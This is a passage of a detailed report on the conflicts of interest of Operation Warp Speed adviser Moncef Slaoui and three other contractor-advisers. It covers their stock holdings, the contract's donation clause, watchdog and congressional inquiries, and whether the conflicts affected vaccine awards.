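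They also could not confirm that Slaoui had sold his Moderna holdings. Company directors normally report such sales to the Securities and Exchange Commission, but Slaoui did not have to because he had resigned from Moderna's board five days earlier. HHS declined to show KFF Health News any record of the sale. KFF estimated that the holdings were worth about $8 million on the day, while ProPublica put the stock he agreed to sell at $12 million. The two figures may cover different assets. Moderna also said that Slaoui had sold everything, and there is no evidence against this, but the public had to rely on statements from two parties with an interest in reassuring it.

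On an HHS podcast released on 31 July, Slaoui said the questions distracted him and his teams, and so made success less likely or slower. Answering letters from Congress does take time, and time was short, but HHS could have spared him most of that work by releasing the statement and the contract in May. His position had softened by October, when he told NPR that he agreed with "the need to be transparent about potential conflicts of interests" and would answer the lawmakers' questions.

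### The other three advisers

The subcommittee obtained the statements of all four advisers. De Notaristefani oversaw manufacturing for the program, and William Erhardt and Rachel Harrigan worked on treatments. Erhardt had left Pfizer only that May, while Harrigan had left in 2010, according to her LinkedIn profile. All three had listed companies in a part of the form for those that "the Government has determined" were not involved in COVID-19 products. Companies listed there were exempt from the donation clause, so an adviser could keep any gains from them.

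The Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis argued that these certifications appeared to be wrong, and its letter to ADV gave these examples:

- **Pfizer** (Erhardt and Harrigan) had announced its vaccine project with BioNTech on 17 March. In July the government ordered 100 million doses for about $1.95 billion.
- **Thermo Fisher Scientific** (Erhardt) had received millions of federal dollars for coronavirus testing materials.
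- **PhaseBio Pharmaceuticals** (Erhardt) had begun at least two trials of drugs that might treat COVID-19 patients.
- **Incyte** (Erhardt) was working with the Food and Drug Administration to study its main drug in patients with a dangerous immune reaction linked to COVID-19.
- **Teva** (de Notaristefani) made hydroxychloroquine, which researchers had studied as a possible treatment.

HHS had a partial defense that it does not seem to have used. In de Notaristefani's copy, the sentence the subcommittee quoted goes on to cover companies that "are otherwise not related to my performance of work under this contract." If Erhardt and Harrigan signed the same wording, HHS could have argued that their Pfizer shares were irrelevant because they worked on treatments and Pfizer was making a vaccine. It could have made a similar argument about hydroxychloroquine for de Notaristefani, who worked on vaccine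 manufacturing.

That defense does not work for all of Erhardt's holdings. PhaseBio and Incyte were testing treatments, which was his own field. PhaseBio had announced a trial in hospitalized COVID-19 patients on 27 May, the day before he reported his holdings. His list was wrong or out of date almost as soon as he signed it, though an official might easily have missed a press release from the previous afternoon.

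It is also unclear who made the determinations. The advisers signed a certification about what the government had decided, and de Notaristefani's copy has only his electronic signatures and doesn't include an official's name or any reasons for the decision. HHS told KFF Health News that the advisers complied with the ethical standards for contractors, but its spokeswoman declined to discuss the certifications with ProPublica. When an ethics officer clears an employee's holdings, superiors and investigators can trace the decision to that officer. Here, nobody outside HHS could tell whether an official had looked up the companies, accepted the advisers' descriptions or considered only the advisers' particular jobs.

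### Complaints to the watchdogs

On 28 May, months before these details came out, Holman and Jorge began asking for an official ruling on whether Slaoui should be a special government employee. They wrote to the HHS inspector general and OGE.

The HHS inspector general can investigate the department and report the findings, but does not manage its staff. Robert DeConti, an assistant inspector general, answered on 13 July that Slaoui would probably serve more than 130 days and so could not be a special government employee. The office then dismissed the request. DeConti was probably right that Slaoui would exceed the limit, but exceeding it does not turn an employee into a contractor.

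After critical press coverage, DeConti wrote again on 31 July, the day HHS announced the Sanofi and GSK award. He said that his office had no authority to reclassify anyone, and he referred questions about Slaoui's status to HHS's human resources office or OPM and questions about his investments to HHS's ethics lawyers or OGE. The inspector general had not ruled on the conflict, as Government Executive's *Democrats Ask Watchdog to Review Hiring of 'Operation Warp Speed' Chief Scientist* noted, so Public Citizen's *HHS Feels Heat on Vaccine Development Conflicts of Interest* overstates the first reply when it calls it a "green light" for Slaoui to profit from contracts he would help award. Holman's complaint that the office was only "shuffling paperwork around" is fairer, because he and Jorge had asked for an evaluation, which an inspector general can give without having the power to act on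 it.

In August, Holman and Jorge tried again with *Second Request, Employment Status of Moncef Slaoui*, which asked the inspectors general of HHS and OPM whether Slaoui was a regular employee and added the three other advisers to the request. They said an inspector general was more likely to be fair and independent than the agencies DeConti had suggested. It is unclear how either office answered.

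OGE oversees financial disclosure across the executive branch, so it was the natural body to ask about Slaoui's shares. But its authority covers employees, and HHS had classified him as a contractor. Holman and Jorge had sent OGE their first complaint in May, two months before DeConti suggested that they contact it. Their August letter describes both of the inspector general's replies but mentions no reply from OGE.

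Holman and Jorge sent their complaint to Azar and to the director of OPM, which sets personnel policy for the civil service. If OPM ever gave an opinion, it did not change Slaoui's status, and he was still a contractor when he resigned in January 2021.

On 29 October, Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Katie Porter asked the inspector general of GSA, the purchasing agency, to review how HHS had chosen ADV and whether ADV's advisers should have been employees. Their letter, published by Warren's office (2020), requested a reply by 19 November. The inspector general's office declined to comment to Government Executive, and it is unclear whether it opened a review. GSA's inspector general may have been a poor choice, since NIH had placed the order and the lawmakers did not explain why that office should examine it.

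Each of these offices had a plausible reason to leave the matter to someone else. The ethics rules they could enforce applied to Slaoui only if he was an employee, and the department with the most direct say over his status had decided he was not.

### The House subcommittee and ADV

Clyburn's subcommittee could demand documents and publish them. The House had authorized its chairman to issue subpoenas on the development of vaccines and treatments, and contractors have no general exemption from congressional subpoenas. The subcommittee could not reclassify Slaoui or make him sell any holdings.

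The subcommittee sent letters to HHS, ADV and Slaoui on 12 August 2020. In the letter to Slaoui, quoted in Law360's *House Panel Seeks Answers On Virus Vaccine Campaign*, Clyburn said it was "unclear whether you have undisclosed conflicts" because of the way the administration had structured his employment. ADV was due to produce four categories of documents by 26 August, and the subcommittee gave it an extra week. On 2 September its lawyer sent four documents totalling 18 pages, all of them advisers' statements, and said the firm fully intended to cooperate. Six days later the lawyer told the subcommittee's staff that ADV would produce nothing more without a subpoena.

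The lawyer objected that the request was too burdensome and that ADV had signed non-disclosure agreements that could expose it to legal action if it handed over documents voluntarily. According to the subcommittee, the lawyer would not discuss ways to reduce the burden and did not identify the agreements. Clyburn replied that a private contract cannot limit Congress's power to investigate, and cited earlier cases in which committees under both parties had obtained documents from contractors.

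HHS's own form may have contributed to the problem. Advisers used it to report their holdings, but it also barred them from revealing any aspect of their work to outsiders without government authorization. If this was one of the agreements the lawyer had in mind, HHS could have removed the obstacle by giving permission.

Clyburn gave ADV until 25 September to choose between cooperation and a subpoena. It is unclear whether he issued a subpoena. HHS wrote to him on 23 September, and Slaoui met him on 27 October and promised to provide information. HHS released the contract on 30 October. The contract may have satisfied part of Clyburn's request, but it would not have answered every question about how HHS came to use ADV.

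The Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis went further in a later case. Steven Hatfill had worked without pay during the pandemic as a medical adviser to Peter Navarro, a senior aide to Trump. In 2021, after Trump had left office, the subcommittee subpoenaed Hatfill for documents he had withheld since April.

### Politics and the administration's replies

The members of Congress who pressed HHS in these letters were all Democrats, and KFF Health News describes Public Citizen as a liberal group. Four days before the presidential election, White House spokesman Michael Bars called the lawmakers' October letters "false, politically motivated attacks." He said the administration was grateful for Slaoui's contributions and pointed out that four vaccines were in the last phase of trials. HHS relied throughout on the approval of its career ethics officers.

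The Democrats had a political motive, and it may have affected how they presented the evidence. The subcommittee's letter, for instance, left out the half of the certification that might have helped HHS. But whatever the motives of those who published the forms, Slaoui did list Lonza, and Erhardt and Harrigan did report Pfizer. In the statement NPR quoted, Bars did not identify anything false in the letters. HHS made a stronger point when it cited its ethics officers, but those officers had applied the standards for contractors, and the critics objected that HHS had chosen the wrong standards.

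Public reports also help whichever party is out of power. Senator Roger Marshall, a Republican, later obtained largely unredacted copies of Fauci's disclosures for 2019 and 2020. Democrats who wanted the same information about Slaoui could not request it, because he had no public report.

### The proposed Coronavirus Oversight and Recovery Ethics Act

Warren, Blumenthal and several colleagues had already drafted a bill that would have changed this. They published a discussion draft of the Coronavirus Oversight and Recovery Ethics (CORE) Act on 12 May 2020, three days before Trump announced Slaoui's appointment. Their main concern then was Congress's $2.2 trillion pandemic relief law. In their summary, *Coronavirus Oversight and Recovery Ethics Act of 2020 (CORE Act)* (2020), they warned that the administration could misuse the law's $500 billion fund for corporations to enrich large companies.

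The bill still fitted Slaoui's case well. Public Citizen, which led more than 50 organizations in supporting it, said it would have set conflict-of-interest standards for hiring contractors. It would also have made pandemic advisers such as Slaoui file public reports of their financial interests, according to *Warren, Blumenthal, Jayapal Obtain and Release Troubling New Information* (2020), from Senator Elizabeth Warren's office. Her office announced the bill's formal introduction on 15 June, the day three of its sponsors first wrote to HHS about Slaoui.

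Neither version became law. The Senate bill had 15 sponsors, 14 of them Democrats, and died after going to the homeland security committee, according to LegiScan's *CORE Act Coronavirus Oversight and Recovery Ethics Act of 2020* (2020). LegiScan lists 21 sponsors for the House version, all Democrats, and shows that it died after going to ten committees. Republicans controlled the Senate, but Democrats controlled the House, so Republican opposition cannot fully explain why the bill failed. The bill covered oversight of the entire pandemic response, and a narrower one on disclosure by advisers might have needed approval from fewer committees.

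The 2025 rewrite of the acquisition rules did not solve the problem the bill addressed, because the public still does not see the results when contractors screen their own staff for conflicts.

Public reports do not guarantee that officials follow the rules. Campaign Legal Center (2026), a watchdog group, alleged in a complaint that HHS's general counsel had kept some investments he had agreed to sell within 90 days of his confirmation, and had continued buying others he was not allowed to own. The group found the purchases in his own transaction reports. OGE had already declined to certify one of those reports, citing "continued non-compliance with ethics agreement." Slaoui did not have to file transaction reports, so a watchdog group could not have checked his Moderna sale in the same way.

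## Selling, stepping aside, waivers and the promise to donate gains

A federal employee with Slaoui's GSK stake would have had to sell it, stay out of decisions that affected the company, or obtain a waiver. Slaoui instead kept the shares and promised to donate certain gains to NIH. Under Section 208, such a promise is not an alternative to those three options, so HHS could accept it only because it treated him as a contractor.

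### The Moderna sale

Divestiture is the easiest remedy to check. Once officials have sold an asset, they no longer gain or lose when their decisions change its value, so nobody has to monitor their meetings or guess at their motives. But they give up future income and gains, usually owe tax on past gains, and may have to sell at a bad price.

On Monday, 18 May 2020, three days after Trump announced Slaoui's appointment, Moderna published the partial trial results that lifted its shares. Common Dreams summarized them as showing immunity in eight of 45 volunteers. That same day, Slaoui agreed to sell his Moderna holdings after what the Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis called "widespread public pressure." HHS dated the sale to Wednesday, 20 May, and Common Dreams to Tuesday, 19 May.

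KFF Health News's estimate of about $8 million is probably closer to what Slaoui received than the $12 million in most news reports. He had 155,438 options, including 18,270 that Moderna had granted him in April. At $80 each, Moderna's closing share price on 18 May, they come to $12.4 million, the figure the subcommittee used. That calculation would include the April options, which he said Moderna had canceled, and ignore the price he had to pay to turn the rest into shares. KFF accounted for the exercise price and left out the April options.

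HHS told NPR that Slaoui would also donate to cancer research all the value his Moderna shares had gained between the evening of 14 May, before the announcement, and their sale, WSHU reported. On KFF's estimates, the promise would have required him to donate about $1 million, rather than the $2 million that press reports suggested at the peak, and left him with about $7 million before tax.

The starting date for this pledge was reasonable but slightly generous to Slaoui. He had built up most of the options' value as a director, before he had any government role. But by his own account, Azar offered him the job on 6 May, so he kept whatever the options gained in the eight days between the offer and the starting date. HHS did not name the charity in its statement to NPR.

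Slaoui's contract took effect on 18 May, so despite the delay he held the Moderna options for at most two days as an adviser. If HHS's account is right, the sale kept him from profiting when Operation Warp Speed chose Moderna as a finalist, which the press reported on 3 June, and when the government awarded the company another $472 million on 26 July.

### The GlaxoSmithKline shares

Slaoui kept his GSK shares partly for his retirement and partly out of sentiment. He told the *New York Times* that he had "never sold a single share of any company in my life," according to Common Dreams.

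Reports also differ on how many shares he had. KFF reported nearly 500,000, while Common Dreams reported about 240,000 "shares and share equivalents." Both may be right, because each of GSK's American depositary shares, which trade in New York, represented two ordinary London shares. If the 240,000 were depositary shares, they would equal 480,000 ordinary shares, worth about $10 million at May 2020 prices.

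GlaxoSmithKline reported a dividend of 80 pence a share for 2020. An owner of nearly 500,000 ordinary shares would have received almost £400,000 (roughly half a million dollars), about 5 percent of the stake's value.

His need for income explains why he wanted investments that paid dividends, but a diversified fund could also have paid them, perhaps at a lower rate, and would have been safer for a retired person than keeping $10 million in one company. Tax was a better reason not to sell, because someone who has received shares over three decades may have a large gain on them, and a sale makes the tax on all of it due at once.

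### The tax deferral he could not have used as a contractor

Congress dealt with this problem for employees in Section 1043 of the Internal Revenue Code, which allows a person who sells to comply with ethics rules to postpone the tax. The process has four steps:

1. Before selling, the employee applies for a certificate of divestiture through the agency's ethics office.
2. The Office of Government Ethics (OGE) decides whether the sale is reasonably necessary to comply with conflict-of-interest rules, and issues the certificate if it is.
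3. The employee sells and, within 60 days, puts the proceeds into Treasury securities or approved diversified funds.
4. The employee pays no tax on the gain until selling the replacement investment, which takes on the original cost of the old shares for tax purposes.

Suppose an executive had shares worth $10 million that originally cost $2 million. An ordinary sale in 2020 would have produced a taxable gain of $8 million. At the top federal rate of 23.8 percent, including the tax on investment income, the tax would have been about $1.9 million. With a certificate, the executive could have kept the full $10 million invested. Slaoui's tax would have depended on the original cost of his shares, which he did not publish.

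The deferral covers regular executive branch employees, and their spouses and dependent children when the ethics rules treat the family's holdings as the employee's own. Congress expressly excluded special government employees. Contractors do not qualify either, because the law applies only to federal officers and employees.

Warren and colleagues wanted HHS to hire Slaoui as a special government employee and have him sell his holdings, which could have left him with a large immediate tax bill. Regular employment suited the expected length of his service better and would have let him ask to defer the tax. The lawmakers could have strengthened their case by pointing this out.

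One plausible reason for excluding special government employees is that a wealthy investor might otherwise accept a few days of government work to postpone a tax bill. Most of these employees can also step aside from the occasional matter that affects their investments. But the exclusion applies both to a consultant who attends four meetings a year and to an emergency adviser with a large holding in the industry the program funds, who has a much stronger claim to the deferral.

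### What a sale leaves in place

Selling is harder when an asset has no ready buyer. Slaoui kept his partnership in Medicxi, a venture capital firm with investments in companies researching vaccines and treatments, according to Common Dreams. A partner in such a firm usually cannot sell the stake on an exchange, and a forced sale may bring a low price. The White House told the *Times* that it had reviewed his affiliations and found no conflict in several cases because his advisory roles were unrelated to coronavirus work. That explanation addresses his roles more than any financial interest he had in the firm's investments.

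Slaoui may also have kept a post at Galvani, one of GSK's companies, while he led the program. Democratic lawmakers said in October 2020 that he still held a leadership position there. Citeline's *Moncef Slaoui Fired From GSK Role After Sexual Harassment Inquiry* reported that GSK later dismissed him as chairman of the company, after outside investigators substantiated allegations against him. The lawmakers' claim is more plausible because he held the post soon after leaving the program. Even if he had sold all his GSK shares, he would have had to leave that post to end his formal connection with GSK.

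### Why recusal left so little of the job

Recusal works well when the matters an official must avoid are a small part of the job. A bank regulator who owns shares in one regional bank can leave that bank to a colleague and still supervise dozens of others.

Operation Warp Speed had a limited number of vaccine candidates and a large interest in comparing them. If Slaoui had avoided only the Sanofi and GSK vaccine, he could still have influenced its prospects by praising or criticizing the alternatives. A fuller recusal would have ruled out ranking the candidates and affected several other parts of the job:

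- **Sharing out scarce supplies.** Factory space, raw materials and trial volunteers that went to one company might not be available to another.
- **Reading rivals' trial results.** A strong result for a competitor could reduce the need for GSK's vaccine, while a failure could increase it.
- **Advising on treatments.** GSK was also developing an antibody treatment with Vir Biotechnology, so moving him to the treatment side would not have fully solved the problem.

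Section 208 would not necessarily have barred Slaoui from every conversation about a rival, because it applied only where the effect on GSK was direct and predictable. A technical question about Moderna's freezer temperatures would be very unlikely to meet that standard. He could have helped companies solve production problems or advised on safety monitoring for all the vaccines. HHS would still have needed someone else to advise on which vaccines to buy, and that person would have been closer to a chief scientific adviser than Slaoui was.

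Recusal would also have deprived the program of his knowledge of GSK. After thirty years there, he was probably better placed than most outsiders to judge whether its staff could deliver what they promised. Recusal in a small team works best when the substitute reports to someone else. If his replacement on GSK matters had normally reported to him, that person might have hesitated to recommend something that hurt the chief adviser's retirement savings.

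It is unclear whether Slaoui stepped aside from any discussion of GSK. In an October 2020 letter from the Office of Senator Warren, the lawmakers asked him how involved he had been in discussions or decisions affecting the company or its competitors. In its public defense, HHS cited his contractor status, his Moderna sale, his resignations and the donation promise, but did not mention a recusal.

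### Waivers and the limits for small holdings

A waiver costs the appointee nothing, but it leaves the conflict in place. Its value depends on whether the official who signs it has honestly assessed the size of the interest and the appointee's role.

For an ordinary waiver, the employee must first disclose the interest in full to the official responsible for the appointment. OGE's regulations suggest what that official should consider in applying the "not so substantial" test:

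- the value of the interest, and its size relative to the person's other assets
- the importance of the person's role, and how much discretion it involves
- the sensitivity of the matter
- the government's need for that person

Slaoui would have had a difficult case, given the size of his stake and his influence over a program that was choosing between GSK and its competitors. A 1 percent change in GSK's share price would have changed the value of his holding by about $100,000. His best argument was that one vaccine mattered little to a company of GSK's size. GSK reported a total operating profit of £7.8 billion for 2020, so no single federal award was likely to decide whether it could pay its dividend.

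HHS's argument about scarcity better fits the more lenient waiver for special government employees on formal advisory committees. These committees normally must hold open meetings and have a balanced membership. HHS could have used such a committee for advice on vaccine science, but running a program through it from week to week would have been slow and public.

OGE also exempts small investments from Section 208 without an individual waiver. These were the main limits for publicly traded investments when Slaoui served:

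| Type of matter or investment | Limit on the employee's holdings |
|---|---|
| Contract or other matter with specific parties | $15,000 in total in the companies that are parties |
| The same kind of matter, for companies affected by it that are not parties | $25,000 in total |
| General policy affecting an industry | $25,000 in any one company and $50,000 in all affected companies |
| Funds concentrated in an affected industry | $50,000 in total |
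| Diversified mutual funds | No limit |

These limits also count the holdings of a spouse and minor children. Slaoui's GSK stake was more than 600 times the limit for a company that was party to a contract. Moving all the money into a drug industry fund would also have put him far over the limit. He could have held any amount in a broad stock market fund.

A waiver would have had one clear advantage over the contract with ADV, because an official would have had to sign it and explain why a $10 million stake was acceptable, and anyone could have asked for a copy. Much like a waiver, the contract let Slaoui keep the shares and advise on competing vaccines, but it didn't require anyone to determine that the stake was acceptable.

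### What Slaoui promised to donate

HHS described the donation clause in two ways. Its July 2020 letter to Congress, as quoted by the Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis, said Slaoui would "donate any increase in the value" of the holdings to NIH. Two weeks later, an HHS official told Law360 that if Slaoui's GSK shares gained more than "the average pharmaceutical index," he would donate the difference. Under the second version, he could make a large profit and owe nothing if the shares gained no more than the index.

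He almost certainly promised to donate only the amount by which his shares outperformed a pharmaceutical stock index during his service. NPR had the contract when it reported this, and ProPublica described the same calculation in September, after the subcommittee released his statement. The passage the subcommittee quoted from that statement covers when he must pay, not how to calculate the amount. "Any increase" was therefore a misleading summary of the promise, whether or not HHS meant to mislead.

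Under the index reading, the calculation is:

**donation = starting value × (return on GSK shares − return on the index), with a minimum of zero**

The table applies this to a stake that starts at $10 million, using three invented sets of returns. It leaves out dividends.

| Return on GSK shares | Return on the index | Donation if "any increase" counted | Donation under the index reading | What Slaoui gains or loses under the index reading |
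|---|---|---|---|---|
| +20% | +12% | $2 million | $0.8 million | Keeps $1.2 million |
| +20% | +25% | $2 million | Nothing | Keeps $2 million |
| −10% | −5% | Nothing | Nothing | Loses $1 million |

Slaoui ends up with the lower of GSK's return and the index's. He owes NIH any gain above the index's return, and owes nothing if GSK does worse than the index.

A reasonable argument for using an index is that drug shares can rise for reasons unrelated to an adviser, such as lower interest rates or a general stock market recovery. Subtracting the industry's return is meant to separate gains particular to GSK, which an adviser might have influenced, from those any investor in drug companies would have made. Economists use a similar comparison to estimate how news affected a company's shares.

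But HHS had told the lawmakers that the contract would ensure Slaoui was not "in a position to gain financially" from his work. A donation measured against an index cannot guarantee that when the program is large enough to affect the index. Operation Warp Speed was supporting several major drug companies, and a successful vaccine could lift many of their shares together. If the program's success raised the index return in the first example from 12 to 16 percent while GSK's return stayed at 20 percent, Slaoui's donation would fall from $800,000 to $400,000, and he would keep the other $400,000 because the program had helped the rest of the industry.

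If the index included GSK, the company's gains would also raise the benchmark. If GSK made up 5 percent of the index, for example, a 20 percent rise in its shares would add one percentage point to the index and reduce the donation by $100,000. Neither NPR nor ProPublica named the index in its report, so readers could not work out the size of this effect.

### The result in a falling market

ProPublica reported in late September 2020, without giving percentages, that both GSK's shares and the index had fallen since Slaoui joined the program. GSK's shares were still below their May 2020 price when he left in early 2021, so he would have owed nothing on them if the rule had been to donate "any increase."

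The index formula could in theory have required a donation even if the shares had lost value. If GSK had fallen by 10 percent and the index by 15 percent, Slaoui would have owed $500,000 under the formula after losing $1 million. HHS probably did not intend that, since its official spoke of shares that "accrue more value," and a clause about increases should not apply when the shares have fallen. Slaoui therefore likely owed NIH nothing on the GSK shares. He had also lost money on paper by keeping them, although the dividends made up for part of the loss.

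He would have been better off selling the GSK shares in May 2020, at least before tax. The conflict could still have been harmful, because nobody knew then which way the shares would move. OGE's regulations define a financial interest as the potential for gain or loss, and an adviser whose retirement fund is shrinking has a reason to avoid decisions that would shrink it further.

### What the clause left out

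Terms like Slaoui's give an adviser more reason to protect a struggling company than to promote a successful one. If he expected to honor the donation clause in full and soon, he had little to gain from pushing GSK's shares above those of its competitors during his service. But he would still have borne the entire loss if the program had dropped GSK's vaccine and the shares had fallen behind the industry.

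He also kept the dividends. In a letter published by the Office of Senator Warren, the lawmakers called his remark about relying on that income a "stunning admission." A single vaccine decision was unlikely to threaten the dividends of a company as large as GSK, but they were still a private benefit from the company and probably came to several hundred thousand dollars over his nine months of service. In the first example above, half a year of dividends would have covered almost a third of the donation.

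The clause measured the gain when his service ended. Warren and colleagues pointed out that shares might rise later because of decisions he had made in office. Share prices partly reflect expected profits, so the July award could have raised GSK's price while he was still serving. But the Sanofi and GSK vaccine was still in development when he left. A later successful trial or approval could have raised the price again, and he would have kept that gain.

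The amount he would have owed also depended on when his service ended, and reports of his last day differ. On a $10 million stake, he would have owed another $100,000 for each percentage point by which GSK outperformed the index, so even a few weeks could have changed the total.

KFF Health News noted that the donation requirement also left out stock options. This mattered less for Slaoui once he had sold his Moderna holdings, but another executive with the same agreement could have kept options. Their value could have risen much faster than that of the shares, because an option holder benefits from a rise in the share price without having paid for the shares.

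### Payment after two deaths

Slaoui could donate during his lifetime or in his will. If he chose the will, he could delay the gift until the "last death" of himself and his spouse, according to the Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis, which called the requirement "toothless." ProPublica reported that he was 61 and his wife was 50. NIH might therefore have had to wait until the 2050s or later.

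The delay greatly reduces what a donation costs. Suppose Slaoui owed $800,000 and his surviving spouse died 35 years after he left the program. If the clause added no interest, and he could earn 5 percent a year after tax, he would need to set aside only about $145,000 at the start to cover the full gift. The couple could use the remaining gain, and any income from it, for the rest of their lives. Craig Holman objected to this when he told ProPublica that Slaoui would "live out his life with those profits."

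Calling the promise "toothless" is a little too strong, since the statement said the money "shall be donated" and an estate can owe money under a contract. In August 2020, before it had the statement, the Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis told Slaoui it was unclear whether he had any enforceable duty to donate. The statement partly answered that question, but to enforce the promise, an official decades later would still need to know about it, find the estate and calculate the debt.

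HHS's form recorded no amounts, so nobody could calculate a donation from it alone, though HHS may have kept the figures elsewhere. Outsiders could not check the size of a donation even if they knew the index.

HHS could have negotiated a much stronger promise without making Slaoui sell his shares. It could have recorded the number of shares and their starting price, claimed the whole increase and the dividends, and required him to pay the money into a separate account when he left. It could also have calculated the gains again a year or two later to capture some of those that followed his decisions. Slaoui might have refused these terms, but they would have let him keep the shares he wanted for his retirement, and he said he had not taken the job to enrich himself.

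Even under these terms, he could still have lost money if GSK's share price fell. HHS could have agreed to cover his losses, but that would have been hard to justify to taxpayers. He could also have hedged the shares with financial contracts. A hedge that canceled both his gains and his losses would have had nearly the same economic effect as a sale, but it would have cost money and been harder for outsiders to verify. Selling the shares and buying a diversified fund would have been simpler, and as a regular employee he could have asked to postpone the tax on the sale.

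## Whether the conflict affected decisions or public trust

Slaoui had a financial interest in GSK's share price throughout his service, but that does not show that he acted on it. No investigator is known to have found that he or another adviser skewed an award, though investigators saw few of the records that could have revealed it. His critics had good grounds to expect damage to public trust, but nobody seems to have measured any.

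### The vaccine awards

By 15 October 2020, Operation Warp Speed had publicly backed six vaccine candidates with more than $10 billion, according to GAO. Advisers had reported interests in companies behind three of them. The table uses the dates and sums that HHS announced.

| Companies | Technology | Advisers' reported interests | Federal money before Slaoui arrived | Main awards after he arrived | Outcome in the United States |
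|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sanofi and GSK | Protein | Slaoui (GSK shares) | Yes, for Sanofi's early work | Up to $2.1 billion, 31 July 2020 | Never authorized |
| Moderna | mRNA | Slaoui (options until May 2020, and securities in Lonza, its manufacturer) | Yes, up to $483 million | $472 million, 26 July; $1.5 billion, 11 August | Authorized December 2020 |
| Pfizer and BioNTech | mRNA | Erhardt and Harrigan (Pfizer) | No | $1.95 billion, 22 July | Authorized December 2020 |
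| Janssen (Johnson & Johnson) | Viral vector | None reported | Yes, $456 million | About $1 billion, 5 August | Authorized February 2021 |
| AstraZeneca | Viral vector | None reported | No | Up to $1.2 billion, 21 May | Never authorized |
| Novavax | Protein | None reported | No | $1.6 billion, 7 July | Authorized July 2022 |

Slaoui did not bring GSK's project to the government's attention. HHS had agreed in February 2020 to work with Sanofi on a coronavirus vaccine, and GSK joined that project in April, a month before his appointment. He is also very unlikely to have shaped the AstraZeneca award, which HHS announced three days after his contract took effect. But the government made its largest commitment to Sanofi and GSK while he was chief adviser.

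Public Citizen pointed out that the Sanofi and GSK award was the program's largest investment up to that time, but within two weeks Moderna was in line for more, up to $2.5 billion. *Coronavirus Subcommittee Seeks Answers on Warp Speed Conflicts of Interests* (Williams, 2020) reported that total alongside the advisers' ties to the companies. The Sanofi and GSK award also looks ordinary per dose. It was meant to buy 100 million doses, which comes to $21 a dose, compared with about $25 for Moderna, $19.50 for Pfizer and $16 for Novavax. These comparisons are rough because some awards paid for trials and factories, while Pfizer's paid only for finished doses.

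The timing looks more suspicious. In early June 2020 the *New York Times* reported that the program had chosen five finalists, not including the Sanofi and GSK vaccine. Eight weeks later that vaccine received the biggest award. An innocent explanation is that the program wanted several technologies in case one failed, and none of the five finalists used the protein technology. The other protein vaccine, from Novavax, was also missing from the June list and received its award in July. The final six included two vaccines of each type.

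Slaoui's direct stake in the award was also small. GSK had about 5 billion shares, so his $10 million holding of nearly 500,000 shares was about 0.01 percent of the company. Sanofi was due to receive most of the $2.1 billion, but even if GSK had received all of it and kept it as profit, Slaoui's proportional share would have been about $210,000. A successful vaccine could have earned GSK much more in later sales, so the small stake does not rule out a financial motive.

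### How the Sanofi and GSK vaccine fared

The vaccine arrived too late to help the American program. In December 2020 the companies announced that it had produced a weak immune response in older adults, because the doses contained too little of the active ingredient. They had to reformulate it and repeat the mid-stage trial. According to GAO, at the end of January 2021 it was the only one of the six vaccines that had not begun a phase 3 trial, the large final test of whether a vaccine works.

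In February 2022 Sanofi and GSK reported that their vaccine was about 58 percent effective against symptomatic COVID-19. The Pfizer and Moderna vaccines had been about 95 percent effective in 2020, but against earlier variants of the virus. The European Commission approved a version of the Sanofi and GSK vaccine as a booster in November 2022.

The award to Sanofi and GSK may have been a sound decision even though it turned out badly. In July 2020 there was a good case for their vaccine on its merits, because Sanofi already used the same technology in a seasonal flu vaccine, and GSK's adjuvant, an ingredient that strengthens the immune response, was also well established. The dosing problem came to light more than four months after the award. Companies in which no adviser had reported an interest also had setbacks. AstraZeneca's vaccine never won American authorization, and Novavax's took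 until 2022.

Other governments' purchases are better evidence. The European Union agreed in September 2020 to buy up to 300 million doses of the vaccine, and Canada agreed to buy up to 72 million. Slaoui did not advise either buyer. Britain had announced a deal two days before the American one, but it is a weaker comparison because Britain's chief scientific adviser had also worked for GSK and owned its shares. The American award may have somewhat reassured the European and Canadian buyers, but their decisions show that buyers without Slaoui's financial interest could find the vaccine worth ordering.

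The program's success does not show that his decisions were unbiased either. A Republican-led House panel, the Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Pandemic (2024), called Operation Warp Speed "a tremendous success," and three of the six vaccines had emergency authorization by August 2021, when GAO stopped updating its tracker. But officials had backed six vaccines so that the program could succeed even if some failed, which means it could also have succeeded despite a biased choice.

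### What would settle the question

To detect bias, an investigator would have to compare Slaoui's advice with what disinterested experts thought of the same candidates at the time. The published selection criteria are a start. Besides choosing promising technologies, officials considered whether each candidate met three conditions:

- It had robust data from animal studies or early human trials.
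- With the program's help, it could enter a phase 3 trial between July and November 2020 and produce results by the middle of 2021.
- Its maker could reliably produce more than 100 million doses by mid-2021.

Sanofi's experience with flu vaccines helped on manufacturing, but the timetable was harder to meet. When the government made the award, the companies had not yet tested the vaccine in people, and they expected to start phase 3 "by the end of 2020," which could have fallen just outside the window. Novavax also missed the window, since its American phase 3 trial began in late December. Officials who wanted a protein vaccine may have had to accept a slower one.

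The criteria are also weak evidence because GAO took them from an article by Slaoui, who had the conflict of interest, and Matthew Hepburn, the program's director of vaccines. The *New England Journal of Medicine* published it on 26 August 2020, almost four weeks after the Sanofi and GSK award. The criteria may describe the process accurately, but they cannot be an independent check on the decision.

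The records that could settle the matter are scientific reviews written before 31 July by people with no interest in the companies, files on the candidates the program rejected, and the minutes of the board that approved the awards. If Slaoui consistently rated GSK's vaccine higher than those reviewers did, or its rivals lower, that would be evidence of bias. If the reviewers agreed with him, the conflict probably did not change the result. In August 2020, Clyburn asked HHS for documents on how it was selecting vaccines. By late October, HHS, ADV and Slaoui had produced "only a small fraction" of what his Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis wanted, according to its report *Inefficient, Ineffective, and Inequitable* (2020).

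An investigator should also look at what the program declined to buy. News organizations reported in December 2020 that the administration had passed up a chance to order more of Pfizer's vaccine, after a first order that covered only 50 million people. An adviser with GSK shares had some reason to prefer that the program buy other vaccines, while the two former Pfizer executives had an interest in a larger Pfizer order. There is no public evidence that any of them influenced the choice, and officials had an ordinary reason to spread their orders because they did not yet know which vaccine would work.

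### What the investigators found

GAO's February 2021 review covered the vaccines' technology, development and manufacturing. It was not meant to examine the advisers' finances, so the lack of a finding on bias is little evidence of whether they were biased. GAO also had trouble getting documents. It asked for the vaccine contracts in August 2020, received Pfizer's only in late November and was still waiting for other records in mid-December, according to the Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis' *Clyburn, Select Subcommittee Members Press Trump Administration on Vaccine Distribution Efforts* (2020).

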